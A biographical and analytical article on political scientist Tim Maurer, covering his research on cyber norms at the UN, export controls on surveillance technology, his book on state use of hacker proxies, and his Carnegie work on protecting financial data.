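# Tim Maurer: from research on cyber norms to senior counselor at the US Department of Homeland Security

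## Who is Tim Maurer, and how did he come to study cyber norms?

Tim Maurer is a political scientist who studies how states behave in cyberspace. Most of his published work is about the rules governments might accept for hacking one another, and about the non-government hackers they use or tolerate. He spent most of the 2010s at research institutes in Washington, then worked for the Biden administration, and later joined Microsoft. The library catalogue entry for his book, Maurer (2018), *Cyber mercenaries*, gives his year of birth as 1984.

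His main posts, in order:

- 2010: visiting fellow, Global Public Policy Institute, Berlin
- Early 2010s: research associate, Center for Strategic and International Studies, Washington
- Until October 2015: New America, a Washington policy institute, first at its Open Technology Institute and then as head of research of its Cybersecurity Initiative
- 2015 to 2021: Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he came to direct the Cyber Policy Initiative
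- 2021 to 2023: senior counselor to the US Secretary of Homeland Security, Alejandro Mayorkas, and then a director on the staff of the White House National Security Council
- Afterwards: Microsoft, where the World Economic Forum's *Tim Maurer* lists him as a senior director for enterprise resilience and crisis management

### Berlin, Harvard and the UN

Maurer earned a bachelor's degree in political science at the Free University of Berlin and a master's in public policy at Harvard. According to the Carnegie Endowment's staff profile, *Tim Maurer*, he also spent several years working with refugees and in the humanitarian field, including for the United Nations in Rwanda, Geneva and New York. An earlier biography, New America's *Tim Maurer*, adds that his UN work dealt with humanitarian assistance and coordination among UN agencies. He researched his Harvard thesis, on transnational organized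 crime, for the National Security Council, whose staff he later joined.

None of this is about computers, and he seems to have come to cybersecurity through the UN. In the summer of 2010 he was in Berlin interviewing UN officials about what their organizations did on cybersecurity. That date fits what he told the Helsinki Commission, a US government body that monitors human rights, in March 2016, when he said he had spent six years working where human rights, cybersecurity and internet governance meet.

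The doctorate came much later. The Carnegie Endowment's press release on his appointment, *Carnegie Appoints Expert for New Cyberpolicy Initiative* (2015), correctly listed only his two earlier degrees. He defended his dissertation at the Free University on December 13, 2019. *Cyberspace and International Relations* (Maurer 2019) examines how cyberspace shifts power among states, and between states and everyone else. It is a cumulative dissertation, which combines separate pieces of work with a long framing text. Maurer submitted three journal articles, with his 2018 book as supplementary material. One of his two examiners was Ronald Deibert, director of the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto center that investigates digital surveillance. Maurer did nearly all the work described in the following sections as a think-tank researcher, before he had a doctorate.

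### What a norm is

Maurer used the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's definition of a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". A state follows a norm because states of its kind are supposed to, and other states think less of one that doesn't. A cyber norm is such a standard for conduct in cyberspace. In *Cyber Norm Emergence at the United Nations*, Maurer (2011) gave a possible early example: both the Clinton and the George W. Bush administrations shied away from hacking into financial systems, even to pursue terrorists or on the eve of the 2003 Iraq war.

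Unlike a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it, a voluntary norm is not legally binding, even when diplomats have written it down. A government that ignores a General Assembly resolution may damage its reputation, but it has not broken the law by that alone, and no court can hold it to the text. International lawyers call such texts soft law. Drawing on the legal literature, Maurer argued that they can be worth years of negotiation because a loose text suits a subject that is still changing, and because some loose texts become binding obligations as states get used to them.

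Finnemore and Sikkink describe a norm life cycle with three stages:

1. *Emergence.* People or governments with strong views about proper conduct, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade a critical mass of states. They usually need an organization to work through.
2. *Cascade.* Once enough states have come round, the norm passes a tipping point and the rest adopt it quickly.
3. *Internalization.* States take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

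A norm can stall before it gets through all three stages, and it can also decay. Maurer's example of decay was the ban on torture.

### The 2011 paper on the United Nations

Harvard's Belfer Center published the paper in September 2011, when Maurer was in his mid-twenties. He set out to record what states and UN bodies had done about cybersecurity since 1998, and to explain why they had done much more in some years than in others. He used process tracing, which means reconstructing a chain of decisions in enough detail to see what led to what. He worked from resolutions, voting records and press reports, and filled the gaps by interviewing officials. They asked to remain anonymous because most UN organizations had so few people working on the subject that any description would have identified them. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime, for example, had one person working on it full time. When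 he could not support an interview with a published source, he generally required a second person to confirm it.

Maurer divided the negotiations into two streams. The first, on cyber-warfare, ran through the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. Russia led it and wanted a treaty. The United States led the second, on cyber-crime, and introduced a resolution in the Third Committee in 2000 with Russia among the co-sponsors. After two resolutions, the Assembly handed the crime question to a specialist commission in Vienna. Talks there and at the UN's crime congresses focused on whether the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime, should be used worldwide. Russia refused to join it because it allowed foreign police to conduct searches across borders. Each power favored a binding agreement where it felt vulnerable and resisted one where it felt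 strong, though Maurer put this less bluntly.

The paper centers on the history of a single resolution, which Russia introduced in 1998 and every year after that. Maurer divided this history into three phases.

The Assembly adopted it each year from 1998 to 2004 without a vote. The United States and European governments were still wary because they suspected that a treaty on "information security" would give governments an excuse to censor.

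The United States voted against the Russian resolution from 2005 to 2008, and in 2005 it was the only country to do so. The first UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a panel of state-appointed specialists from 15 countries, failed to agree on a report in 2005. According to a member of the Russian delegation, the panel could not settle whether existing international law was enough to deal with hostile uses of the technology. Support for the resolution still grew. Russia had been its only sponsor until 2005, but China and seven other states joined in 2006, and more followed.

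The United States stopped objecting to the Russian resolution in 2009. A second GGE reached consensus in July 2010, and later that year the United States co-sponsored the resolution for the first time, along with about three dozen other countries.

Maurer gave two reasons for the ups and downs. The first was the state of relations between the main players, which can depend on domestic politics. The United States voted no when relations between the Bush administration and the UN were at a low point, and reversed its position after Barack Obama took office promising a "reset" with Russia. The second was outside shocks that changed how senior officials saw the danger, such as the attacks that flooded Estonian websites with traffic in 2007 and similar ones during the war in Georgia in 2008. His chronology fits the first reason better. The United States kept voting no in 2007 and 2008, after the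 attacks on Estonia and then Georgia, and changed its position only under a new president.

Maurer wrote that the life cycle model fitted his findings but could not explain these swings. The model describes the stages of a norm's development and allows for progress that isn't linear, but it doesn't predict what will set a norm back or when. He also left open whether the American shift was strategic or tactical, and whether the change of administration was a cause or only a symptom of a larger trend.

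Much of the evidence that a norm was emerging is a tally of co-sponsors and of years in which the resolution passed without a vote. Maurer called this a very basic model, and his own comparison of the 1998 and 2010 texts gives the best reason to distrust it. The later version no longer asked states to work on definitions, which he thought would have been a first step toward arms control, and it replaced "international principles" with the weaker "international concepts" and "possible measures". The text that the United States finally co-sponsored therefore asked for less than the original, which may partly explain why the list of sponsors grew. In the paper's abstract, Maurer describes norms as "moving towards norm cascade", but in the body he places them in the first stage, which is the safer reading.

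Maurer also found that UN officials did more than carry out the wishes of member states. In a 2010 speech, the head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, proposed that countries vow never to launch a cyberattack first. Maurer saw this as going beyond the agency's traditional role of taking orders from governments.

### New America: human rights as a security question

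Maurer joined the Open Technology Institute as a research fellow. The institute campaigns for open and unrestricted communications networks. He later became head of research at New America's Cybersecurity Initiative and director of its Global Cybersecurity Norms and Resilience Project. His job titles shifted from rights toward security, but the two subjects are hard to separate in his writing from these years.

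In a short essay, *Cybersecurity and the United Nations*, Maurer pointed out that Russia and China speak of "information security" where many other governments say "cybersecurity", and argued that the choice of word matters. Cybersecurity is about protecting computers and networks. Information security, as the Russian and Chinese draft code of conduct used the term, also covers stopping the spread of information that undermines a country's "political, economic and social stability". A government could read that as permission to silence its critics, so the dispute over terms in a disarmament committee was also about free speech.

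His largest project at New America dealt with export controls on surveillance technology. An export control lets a government see what a company wants to sell abroad and to whom, and refuse a license. *Uncontrolled Global Surveillance* (Maurer, Omanovic and Wagner, 2014) argued for extending these controls to surveillance products. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, the archives of fallen regimes showed that Western firms had sold monitoring systems to governments that used them for repression. The Wall Street Journal put the retail market at about $5 billion a year, up from almost nothing in 2001. Existing controls did not cover most of these products. Britain controlled the export of FinFisher, a well-known spyware package, only because it contained encryption. Maurer and his co-authors thought encryption was a poor basis for control, because a vendor could alter or remove it and because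 ordinary people needed fewer restrictions on encryption.

The forum for changing the rules was the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 41 states that keeps common lists of weapons and dual-use goods (products with both civilian and military uses). Its purpose is international security, and it does not oblige members to consider human rights, so the security argument was useful to the campaigners. Maurer and colleagues noted that these tools also strengthen a state's military and its spies, and can reach people in other countries, which brings them within Wassenaar's scope. In December 2013 the members added two items to the lists. France proposed one covering systems that monitor traffic across a whole network. Britain proposed one concerning "intrusion software", which evades or defeats a device's defenses to take or change data, or to make the device run an outsider's instructions.

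The British item covered the equipment and programs used to generate, deliver and operate intrusion software, which is the part that a police force or spy agency buys. It left the intrusion software itself uncontrolled, since otherwise a victim who carried an infected laptop across a border would be an illegal exporter. The authors judged this wording "very narrow" and safe for researchers who look for security flaws, but warned that governments might apply it too broadly. They had in mind the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, when American limits on exporting encryption left many engineers with a lasting distrust of export controls.

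In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that required a license for exports to every country except Canada. Maurer and Diamond (2015) described what followed in *Data, Interrupted*. The draft mentioned zero-day exploits, which take advantage of flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, and it leaned toward refusing licenses. Security researchers routinely write such exploits to prove that a flaw is real and get it fixed, and they send them to colleagues and manufacturers abroad. The code that demonstrates a flaw can be the same code that a spyware company sells, so a rule based on what code does will cover both. A researcher who is unsure of the law may keep quiet about a flaw.

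Hewlett-Packard may already have provided an example. It withdrew its sponsorship from a hacking contest in Japan, citing the difficulty of getting licenses. It would have bought the winning exploits and passed them to manufacturers so they could fix the flaws. Zerodium, a dealer in exploits, offered to buy them instead. Maurer and Diamond acknowledged that Hewlett-Packard's withdrawal might have been a form of lobbying.

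Several human rights groups shared the researchers' worry. Anderson (2015) filed *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar* jointly with Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Open Technology Institute and others. The filing cited Maurer's 2014 report and backed its aim, but the groups asked for broad exemptions for security tools. They also asked Commerce to limit a third part of the British item, on "technology" for developing intrusion software, to transfers to governments or for military or police purposes.

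Maurer blamed the trouble mainly on the American draft, which he said went further than Wassenaar's text. He was only partly right, because the clause on development technology was in the Wassenaar text from the start. The 2014 report quoted that clause but analyzed the item as though it covered only the buyer's equipment. On March 1, 2016, the US government proposed deleting the clause from the international list.

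Two days later Maurer proposed a narrower scheme in *Internet Freedom and Export Controls* (2016), published by the Carnegie Endowment. Companies would need approval only for sales to countries with systematic human rights violations, and the government would refuse by default where there was evidence of past abuse involving such tools. For sales anywhere else, companies would only have to notify the government, which would then learn who was selling what to whom. This answers much of the researchers' objection, because the rules would depend on who the customer is instead of what the code is.

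It does less to address lax regulators. Maurer and Diamond had taken companies' promises to comply as a sign that export controls work, and one of those companies was Hacking Team, an Italian spyware vendor whose clients included Sudan. But in the 2016 statement Maurer quoted testimony that Italy had given Hacking Team a blanket license to export worldwide, which meant that complying required very little of the firm. The American draft lapsed that year amid opposition from industry and civil society, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*, though the Commerce and State Departments later resumed work on controls for surveillance tools.

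## What does Cyber Mercenaries argue, and does it hold up?

The fight over spyware exports concerned companies that sell hacking tools to governments. In *Cyber Mercenaries: The State, Hackers, and Power*, published in January 2018, Maurer turned to the people who do the hacking. He asked why governments use hackers outside their own ranks and how, if at all, they control them.

Early in his doctoral work, Maurer noticed that scholars and investigators were focused on different attackers, which led him to the question. In 2013 scholars were debating whether cyber war would ever take place, mostly meaning war between states. The officials and private analysts who investigated actual break-ins told him about criminals, activists and companies for hire. That year a UN expert group declared that states must not use "proxies" for wrongful acts online, but it did not define the word, which has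 no easy equivalent in other languages. Maurer proposed a definition in a 2016 article for the Journal of Conflict and Security Law and built the book on it.

### What counts as a proxy

Maurer defines a cyber proxy as an intermediary that carries out an offensive cyber action, or contributes to one directly, with a beneficiary knowingly enabling it, actively or passively. Including passive support is unusual because in ordinary English a proxy has authority to act for somebody else, as Mannan (2020) points out in *Projecting Power*, a review of the book. Hackers whom a government merely leaves alone have no such authority. Maurer took the idea of passive support from research on terrorism, where a government can help a group substantially by not stopping it. Without it, the definition would exclude most of what he found in Russia. Because the beneficiary must act knowingly, the definition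 does exclude hackers whose government has no idea what they are doing.

The book's title is misleading. The publisher chose it, while Maurer wanted *Cyber Proxies*. In the text, he rejects "mercenaries" and "privateers" because the words have too many historical associations. The title has since become more confusing because diplomats and technology companies now often use "cyber mercenaries" for the commercial spyware vendors that US policy later targeted. These vendors typically sell a tool that the customer's own officers use to break in. Maurer discusses some of these firms, including Hacking Team, but his main subject is hackers who take part in the operation.

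Governments have several reasons to use hackers as proxies. Many hackers had been hacking for longer than the states that wanted their help, and those states struggled to recruit people as skilled (the United States was an exception). A government can also more easily deny responsibility for an outsider's attack. Hacking through a proxy is cheap and puts no soldiers at risk, which matters most to governments that face elections. And a group with ties to the government may be less inclined to attack the government's own agencies.

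### Three kinds of leash

Maurer sorts these relationships by how much control the state has. He avoids sorting them by motive because hackers often have several motives, and these change. His three types are points along a spectrum, and a state can move between them.

In delegation, the state hires the proxy and tells it what to do. Economists call this a principal-agent relationship, and its problems are well known. The agent has its own interests, may take risks the principal would have avoided, and can grow beyond the principal's control. The usual remedies are to screen agents before hiring them, monitor them, and hire several so that they compete.

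Maurer's example is American contractors such as Raytheon, BAE Systems and ManTech. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm, hires only firms that are American-owned or have a special clearance. Their staff on this work must be US citizens with top secret clearances and may not work remotely. Some work in the same building as their government counterparts. A contractor who sends work abroad or leaks secrets can face civil penalties or arrest. Maurer calls this a tight leash and thinks other governments should copy it.

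In orchestration, the loose leash, a state finds a group that already shares roughly the same goals and gives it money, equipment, intelligence or encouragement. The state needs to supervise the hackers less because they believe in the cause, but it also has less power to stop them when their idea of the cause differs from its own.

Iran is the main example. Students who had hacked independently began working for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the armed forces, which gave them resources. Some of them trained Iranian intelligence staff. Iranian hackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic in 2012, and in 2013 one got into the controls of a small dam about twenty miles from New York City. Another example is the Syrian Electronic Army, which described itself as a group of enthusiastic young people. It had the public support of President Bashar al-Assad, gathered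 military intelligence, and targeted the Syrian opposition.

In sanctioning, which here means toleration rather than economic penalties, the state neither helps the hackers nor stops them. It can control them only by threatening to start enforcing the law. A government may tolerate hackers because they are popular at home, because they make the country look stronger than it is, or because other governments object less to toleration than to active support.

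Maurer found this pattern across the former Soviet Union, which had many skilled programmers, too few good jobs and weak policing. Russian security services knew a lot about the criminals and left them alone as long as their victims were abroad. In 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet-era statue out of the center of its capital, a pro-Russian youth movement took newspaper, bank and government websites offline, and the Russian government did nothing.

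Maurer describes hackers who answer to nobody as "on the loose". In a 2018 summary of the book for Good Authority, a political science site, he argued that less skilled hackers can do more harm because they can't write code precise enough to limit the damage.

Russia doesn't fit neatly into its category either. Maurer coined the term "blitz orchestration" for the 2008 war in Georgia, meaning that a pool of tolerated hackers can become a patriotic force at short notice. He acknowledged that analysts disagree about whether Georgia was a case of orchestration or sanctioning. Russia has also done a good deal more than look away. In November 2017, a 22-year-old Canadian pleaded guilty to working with two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, who had paid him.

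Maurer uses China to show how a state's relationship with hackers can change over time. *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations* (Weber 2018) summarizes his account as follows. The government tolerated patriotic hackers from 1994 to 2003, drew them into militia units over the next decade, and then moved toward delegation under Xi Jinping. Later evidence showed that Maurer was wise to call this last stage "aspirational". The government tightened its control over hackers as it tightened its control over the Chinese internet in general.

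He also observed that liberal democracies seem to control their proxies more tightly than other governments do. He developed this contrast in an article that year, *Cyber Proxies and Their Implications for Liberal Democracies* (Maurer 2018). The book offers little support for it, because the United States is the only democracy among its cases. Maurer had considered Israel but dropped it. He did say that the claim rested on the data then available, and he meant the cases to generate hypotheses for others to test.

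### Who is responsible, and what can governments do?

The three types matter because a state is legally responsible for a private group's hacking only under narrow conditions. Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash (2026) explain these conditions in *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account*, a paper for Chatham House, a London policy institute. The International Court of Justice asks whether the state had "effective control". Paying a group or suggesting targets doesn't meet that test, and tolerating the group is even further from meeting it. A tribunal on the wars in the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test, "overall control", to organized groups in an armed conflict.

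Maurer drew the line between delegation and orchestration at these thresholds, so the rules cover delegation but not the other two types. He concluded that the rules are too demanding to help in most situations that political leaders face.

He looked instead to due diligence, the principle that a state should not knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states. The court stated it in 1949, and UN experts adopted a voluntary version for cyberspace in 2015. A victim who relies on it doesn't have to prove who gave the orders. But governments never agreed on what it requires, and a state that secretly ran an operation is held responsible only for negligence. Most states that have published a legal position call due diligence binding in cyberspace, but the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept it as customary law.

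If a government's responsibility for hackers depends on how much it controls them, it has a reason to avoid tighter control, which would make it easier to blame. The duty of due diligence creates the opposite incentive, because victims can accuse a government that controls its hackers loosely of failing in that duty. Maurer also argued that control is in a government's own interest, since it helps to keep hackers from accidentally starting a crisis and hacking tools from spreading.

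The appeal to self-interest works on governments that fear escalation more than they value confusion, and Russia does not seem to be one of them. Hakmeh and colleagues argue that the disorder among Russia's proxies helps Moscow because it hides who did what and makes it harder to hold anyone to account.

For dealing with other countries' proxies, Maurer listed the usual instruments of foreign policy: diplomacy, information, military and economic pressure, and law enforcement. At home he recommended reporting requirements and regular talks to keep contractors' goals in line with the government's. He expected modest results, and advised governments to nudge and manage because they could not dictate or prohibit. He wrote in 2018 that severe penalties for hacking would lead states to control their hackers more tightly, but that mild ones might backfire because hackers would get better at hiding.

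### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In 2016 hackers broke into the network of Bangladesh's central bank. They watched for months, collected passwords, and reached the bank's connection to SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions. They tried to steal nearly $1 billion, but most of the payment orders failed, and they stole $81 million.

US prosecutors later charged a programmer, Park Jin Hyok, and linked him to a company named Chosun Expo. Mannan uses their account to test Maurer's framework. North and South Korea had jointly set up the company as an e-commerce and lottery business. The South pulled out, and the North continued selling software, freelance services and gambling products. Prosecutors alleged that the company was also a front for the North Korean government. A manager supervised the employees and a separate political attaché monitored them, but they still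 did ordinary programming for paying clients.

Most of this points to delegation. The attaché provided the kind of monitoring that a principal uses on an agent, and prosecutors alleged that the hackers worked on the government's behalf. The ordinary clients don't count against delegation, since American contractors have other customers too. Orchestration would fit better if the state had taken up a group with its own cause, but nothing in Mannan's account suggests that it did. Sanctioning doesn't fit at all if the allegations are true.

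It is less clear whether Chosun Expo was a proxy at all. Mannan thinks it was, because the company kept some distance from the government. But if its hackers belonged to a government unit and the company was only their cover, there was no intermediary, and North Korea robbed the bank itself. Lawyers would treat such a unit as an organ of the state. Chatham House gives Bureau 121, a hacking unit in North Korean military intelligence, as an example. The public facts don't settle the matter. Maurer had considered North Korea as a case study but dropped it after a first review of the evidence.

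### What the reviewers objected to

Mannan admired the framework but thought it stretched the idea of a proxy too far by putting Raytheon in the same category as the Syrian Electronic Army. Raytheon helps the US government prepare operations that the government then carries out, whereas the Syrian Electronic Army carries out its own attacks. Maurer can reply that his definition includes those who contribute directly, and that he devised three types to keep such groups apart. That answers the objection to grouping them, but it doesn't fully solve a problem that also arises with Chosun Expo, which is that the more tightly a state controls a proxy, the less there is to distinguish it from an employee.

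Mannan's other hard case is WikiLeaks, which published emails that Russian intelligence had stolen from the Democratic National Committee. He thinks the definition would make WikiLeaks a proxy when it really belongs in a gray zone. Maurer has the stronger argument here. His dissertation adopts a definition of an offensive cyber operation as getting into a system and exploiting a weakness there to deliver a payload, and publishing the emails afterwards involves neither step.

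Mannan also doubted that fear for the regime's stability explains Russian behavior, suggesting that Russia may want to be a great power again and so may be orchestrating its hackers, not just tolerating them. But that motive doesn't imply orchestration, because a state can tolerate or support hackers for either reason, and Maurer's types depend on what the state does for them. The doubt about motive is fair, though Maurer's framework would hold even if Maurer were wrong about it.

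Weber also found Maurer's contrast between Western "cybersecurity" and Russian and Chinese "information security" too simple, because the United States cares about content too and has long promoted democracy abroad through broadcasters and support for civil society. Russia's preference for information operations may also just mean that deterrence works against more destructive attacks. But a narrower version of Maurer's contrast still holds, since Weber grants that the United States concerns itself with content abroad but not at home, while Russia, Iran and China do both.

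Weber's objection to the line between delegation and orchestration is more interesting. American contractors must be citizens with clearances, so shared allegiance is part of that relationship too. US security firms have been more willing to expose Chinese and Russian hackers than Western ones, without being ordered to, which looks to Weber like orchestration. The example of the security firms is weak, because publishing a report about hackers is not an offensive action. Maurer could reply to the example of the contractors that a clearance is a way of screening agents and that the relationship still rests on a contract, though real relationships probably mix delegation and orchestration.

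Finally, Weber wanted more on how foreign pressure shapes a state's dealings with its hackers. The US indictment of five Chinese officers, for instance, seems to have reduced Chinese espionage. Maurer describes Iran reacting to US-funded projects, and his policy advice assumes outside pressure can work, but he never develops the point into an argument.

### The i-Soon files

The best test so far is a leak from i-Soon, a Chinese security contractor. In February 2024 someone posted more than 500 of its internal documents on the code-sharing site GitHub. Researchers suspected a disgruntled employee, according to IT World Canada, and the files show staff complaining about low pay. The company appeared to have broken into the systems of at least 14 governments. Experts who reviewed the material for Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) believed it was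 genuine.

Some of the evidence about I-Soon fits Maurer's argument well. The company worked mostly for the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, and often targeted Tibetans and Uyghurs. Dakota Cary, an analyst at the security firm SentinelOne, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that much of the foreign hacking made sense given the government's worries about domestic security. Maurer had made the same argument about China, Russia and Iran. Cary also described contractors competing to meet the government's targeting needs, and hiring rivals is a textbook way to control an agent.

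The American charges of March 2025 complicate this. The Justice Department charged 12 Chinese nationals, among them i-Soon employees, two police ministry officers and members of a hacking group known as APT27. In some cases the ministry chose the targets, the Associated Press (2025) reported in *US charges Chinese hackers, government officials in broad cyberespionage campaign*. Choosing the targets is delegation, but i-Soon also sold stolen data to the police and intelligence ministries, and over about a decade it dealt with at least 43 of their bureaus, according to the FBI (2025). The FBI described a system that encourages indiscriminate hacking and gives Beijing deniability.

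None of Maurer's three mechanisms describes a company that steals first and looks for a buyer afterwards, though the case fits somewhere in the middle of his spectrum. It isn't delegation, because nobody directed the theft. It is a poor fit for orchestration, because the hackers want money and don't need to share a cause. And a state that pays for the goods is doing more than tolerating the thief. The files also suggest classifying operations rather than groups, since i-Soon could be closely controlled on one job and hardly at all on the next.

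Hakmeh and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with Russia. They call Maurer's concept integral to their analysis and keep his idea of a range of state involvement. But they find that Russian groups change categories depending on the target or the political moment, and that some fit several at once. They also add commercial enablers, such as hosting providers, which serve malicious hackers without a direct relationship to the state.

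Maurer's types are also hard to apply because they depend on how much control a state has over a group, which outsiders can rarely see. Chatham House reports that Google, Microsoft and the intelligence firm Recorded Future therefore look at what they can observe, such as a group's targets, timing and shared infrastructure, and avoid asserting that a state is in command unless the evidence is overwhelming. It took a leak and a criminal investigation to establish more about i-Soon.

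## What did he do at the Carnegie Endowment?

The Carnegie Endowment hired Maurer as an associate in October 2015 to help lead a new project on norms for offensive cyber operations. He worked with George Perkovich, Carnegie's vice president for studies and a specialist in nuclear strategy, and Ariel Levite, a former senior official of the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission. By March 2017 the project had become the Cyber Policy Initiative, and Maurer was its co-director. He was its director when he left for the government in 2021, according to CyberScoop's *Tim Maurer takes front office DHS cybersecurity job advising Mayorkas*.

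Maurer finished *Cyber Mercenaries* while at Carnegie. Much of his other work there was about getting governments to promise restraint in cyberspace, at first in general and later toward banks in particular.

### The year of global cyber norms

In 2016 Maurer and Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, wrote a brief for a conference there. *Removing the Heat from Cyber Competition and Conflict* (Healey and Maurer, 2016) suggested calling 2015 "the Year of Global Cyber Norms". They wrote that governments had accepted almost no such norms only a few years earlier.

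The groundwork dated from 2013, when a UN expert group (GGE) from 15 countries agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies in cyberspace. China had wanted new law instead. In May 2015 US Secretary of State John Kerry proposed five further norms in a speech in Seoul, and within six months governments had adopted some version of all five:

- *July.* A GGE of 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. States should not damage one another's critical infrastructure or attack the emergency teams that respond to hacking, and they should help a country that asks for assistance.
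- *September.* Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. Xi made a similar promise to Britain a month later, and the press reported another to Germany.
- *November.* The leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, endorsed the GGE's report at their summit in Antalya and adopted the promise on commercial theft.

The promise on commercial theft was the surprising one. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA and the National Security Agency, had said that the United States and four other countries stole secrets only for security, and that every other country also stole for profit.

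Healey and Maurer gave six overlapping reasons for the progress. Governments feared the growing number of attacks, Obama and Xi had taken a personal interest, leaders wanted successful summits, diplomats had worked hard, and the chosen norms were easy for most states to accept. The sixth reason, which casts doubt on the others, is that states may have signed because they would face few consequences for breaking a norm, since an attacker can usually deny responsibility. Michele Markoff, the lead American negotiator, made a similar point to them, writing that states could sign at first with no real penalty and that penalties might follow once compliance had become common practice.

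The authors replied that a norm can succeed even if states sometimes break it, and that "less but not zero" spying would still be a win for the United States. They added that a leader who broke a promise made in person would lose face, and that the other side would have better grounds to respond.

That is a reasonable standard for trade secrets, because each theft avoided is a gain, but it suits power grids less well, since a single attack can do great harm. It also leaves open whether the promise caused the decline. In *UN Body Considers International Cyber Norms*, Maurer (2016) cited the security firm FireEye, which had seen fewer successful break-ins by China-based groups since mid-2014. The decline began more than a year before the agreement, and Maurer wrote only that the agreement may have contributed. The American indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014 fits the timing better.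 It is also unclear whether the improvement lasted. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

### What became of the UN norms

In the same article, from December 2016, Maurer expected the next GGE to produce another consensus report by mid-2017. He thought the Chinese and American governments could work together, though he had doubts about Russia's sincerity. The group failed to agree on a report.

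*Cyberspace and Geopolitics* (Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues, 2020), which Maurer co-wrote, gave several reasons. The group had grown to 25 members, and relations among the great powers had worsened. Members also reportedly disagreed about whether the laws of war, the right of self-defense and the law of countermeasures apply to cyberattacks. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful step that a wronged state may take to make the offender stop. Cuba and Russia were especially opposed to letting states answer a cyberattack by other means.

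The failure undercut a claim in the 2016 brief. Healey and Maurer had written that the argument over whether existing law, especially the laws of war, applies to cyberspace ended in 2013. In 2017, disputes over those laws helped prevent agreement.

The UN then ran two sets of talks at once. The United States sponsored another GGE of 25 countries, and Russia sponsored an "open-ended working group" that any member state could join. Ruhl and colleagues saw a risk that the two would produce conflicting texts, and that Russia would use the working group to rewrite the norms in its favor. Instead, both groups adopted reports by consensus in 2021 that reaffirmed the 2015 norms. A second working group finished in July 2025 with agreement on a permanent UN forum for further talks. The norms have therefore lasted better than the collapse of 2017 suggested, although they remain voluntary.

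In December 2015, five months after the GGE agreed that states should leave critical infrastructure alone, hackers cut off electricity in western Ukraine for several hours. Ruhl and colleagues noted that Russia was reportedly responsible. Russia denied it, and because the norm applies only in peacetime, a lawyer could argue that it did not cover two countries already in conflict.

It's also doubtful that the norm, which forbids damaging or impairing critical infrastructure, covers hackers who get into a network and wait. In February 2024 American security agencies reported that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water operators in the United States. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. China denied involvement, but even if the agencies were right, the hackers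 may not have violated the norm. The term "critical infrastructure" is vague too. Maurer had quoted Eviatar Matania, head of Israel's National Cyber Bureau, who complained that every country defines it differently and that some would call everything critical.

By 2020 Maurer's published view was more cautious. *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* grew out of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, so it reflects other people's opinions as well as his. Microsoft paid for part of the workshop and supported one of the subjects discussed there, the Paris Call, a French-led declaration of principles. By January 2020 the Paris Call had more than 1,000 signatories, including 76 countries, but not the United States, China, Russia or India.

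Ruhl and colleagues were fairly relaxed about the number of competing forums. They worried more that almost anyone can acquire hacking tools, that states hide what they do, and that the great powers disagree about basic concepts such as sovereignty. They also found that states had little reason to comply with the norms, since governments had called out only a few of the worst violations and punished even fewer. They thereby largely conceded the objection that Healey and Maurer had tried to answer in 2016, because governments had mostly not imposed the penalties that Markoff hoped for. Some workshop participants thought that no great power would change its behavior without a "cyber Hiroshima".

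The authors wanted researchers to measure which norms states actually keep and which are only "aspirational". They thought the norm against attacking critical infrastructure looked weak. But states seemed to avoid tampering with financial data, and Maurer had been trying since 2017 to turn that restraint into a formal promise.

### A promise not to alter bank records

In *Towards a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data* (2017), Maurer, Levite and Perkovich asked G20 leaders to pledge that their governments would not carry out or knowingly support anything that "intentionally manipulates the integrity of financial institutions' data and algorithms". The governments would also promise to respond promptly, as far as the law allowed, when another country asked for help against such an attack, if it came from their territory, passed through it or was the work of their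 citizens.

The duty to help was a way around the problem of attribution, much like due diligence in *Cyber Mercenaries*. The authors also expected banks to meet existing security standards, so that they wouldn't rely on the pledge and neglect their own defenses.

Others had made similar proposals earlier, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Protecting Financial Stability*, a web page about the project, credits them. In 2010, Richard Clarke and Robert Knake suggested a broader ban that would also have covered damaging banks' networks and planting destructive code in them for later use. Estonia raised the protection of the financial system in the GGE in 2014.

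Maurer and colleagues chose a narrower target because they thought altered records were more dangerous than an outage. An outage is obvious and ends when the bank restores its systems, but after tampering, a bank may not know which balances are right or when the changes began. The project page quotes a 2017 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study whose participants thought slow corruption might cause more havoc than an attack that stopped a bank at once. Large institutions prepare for a sudden stop, but gradual changes are hard to spot, and the longer they continue, the more backups contain the errors.

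Restoring the records can also be a legal problem. Under "settlement finality" rules, a completed payment generally can't be undone, even if somebody later finds a mistake. Banks also depend on one another's records, so doubts about one bank can spread to others. If the attacked bank fails, the damage may reach countries that had nothing to do with the attack, much as the damage from Lehman Brothers' collapse in 2008 spread across borders.

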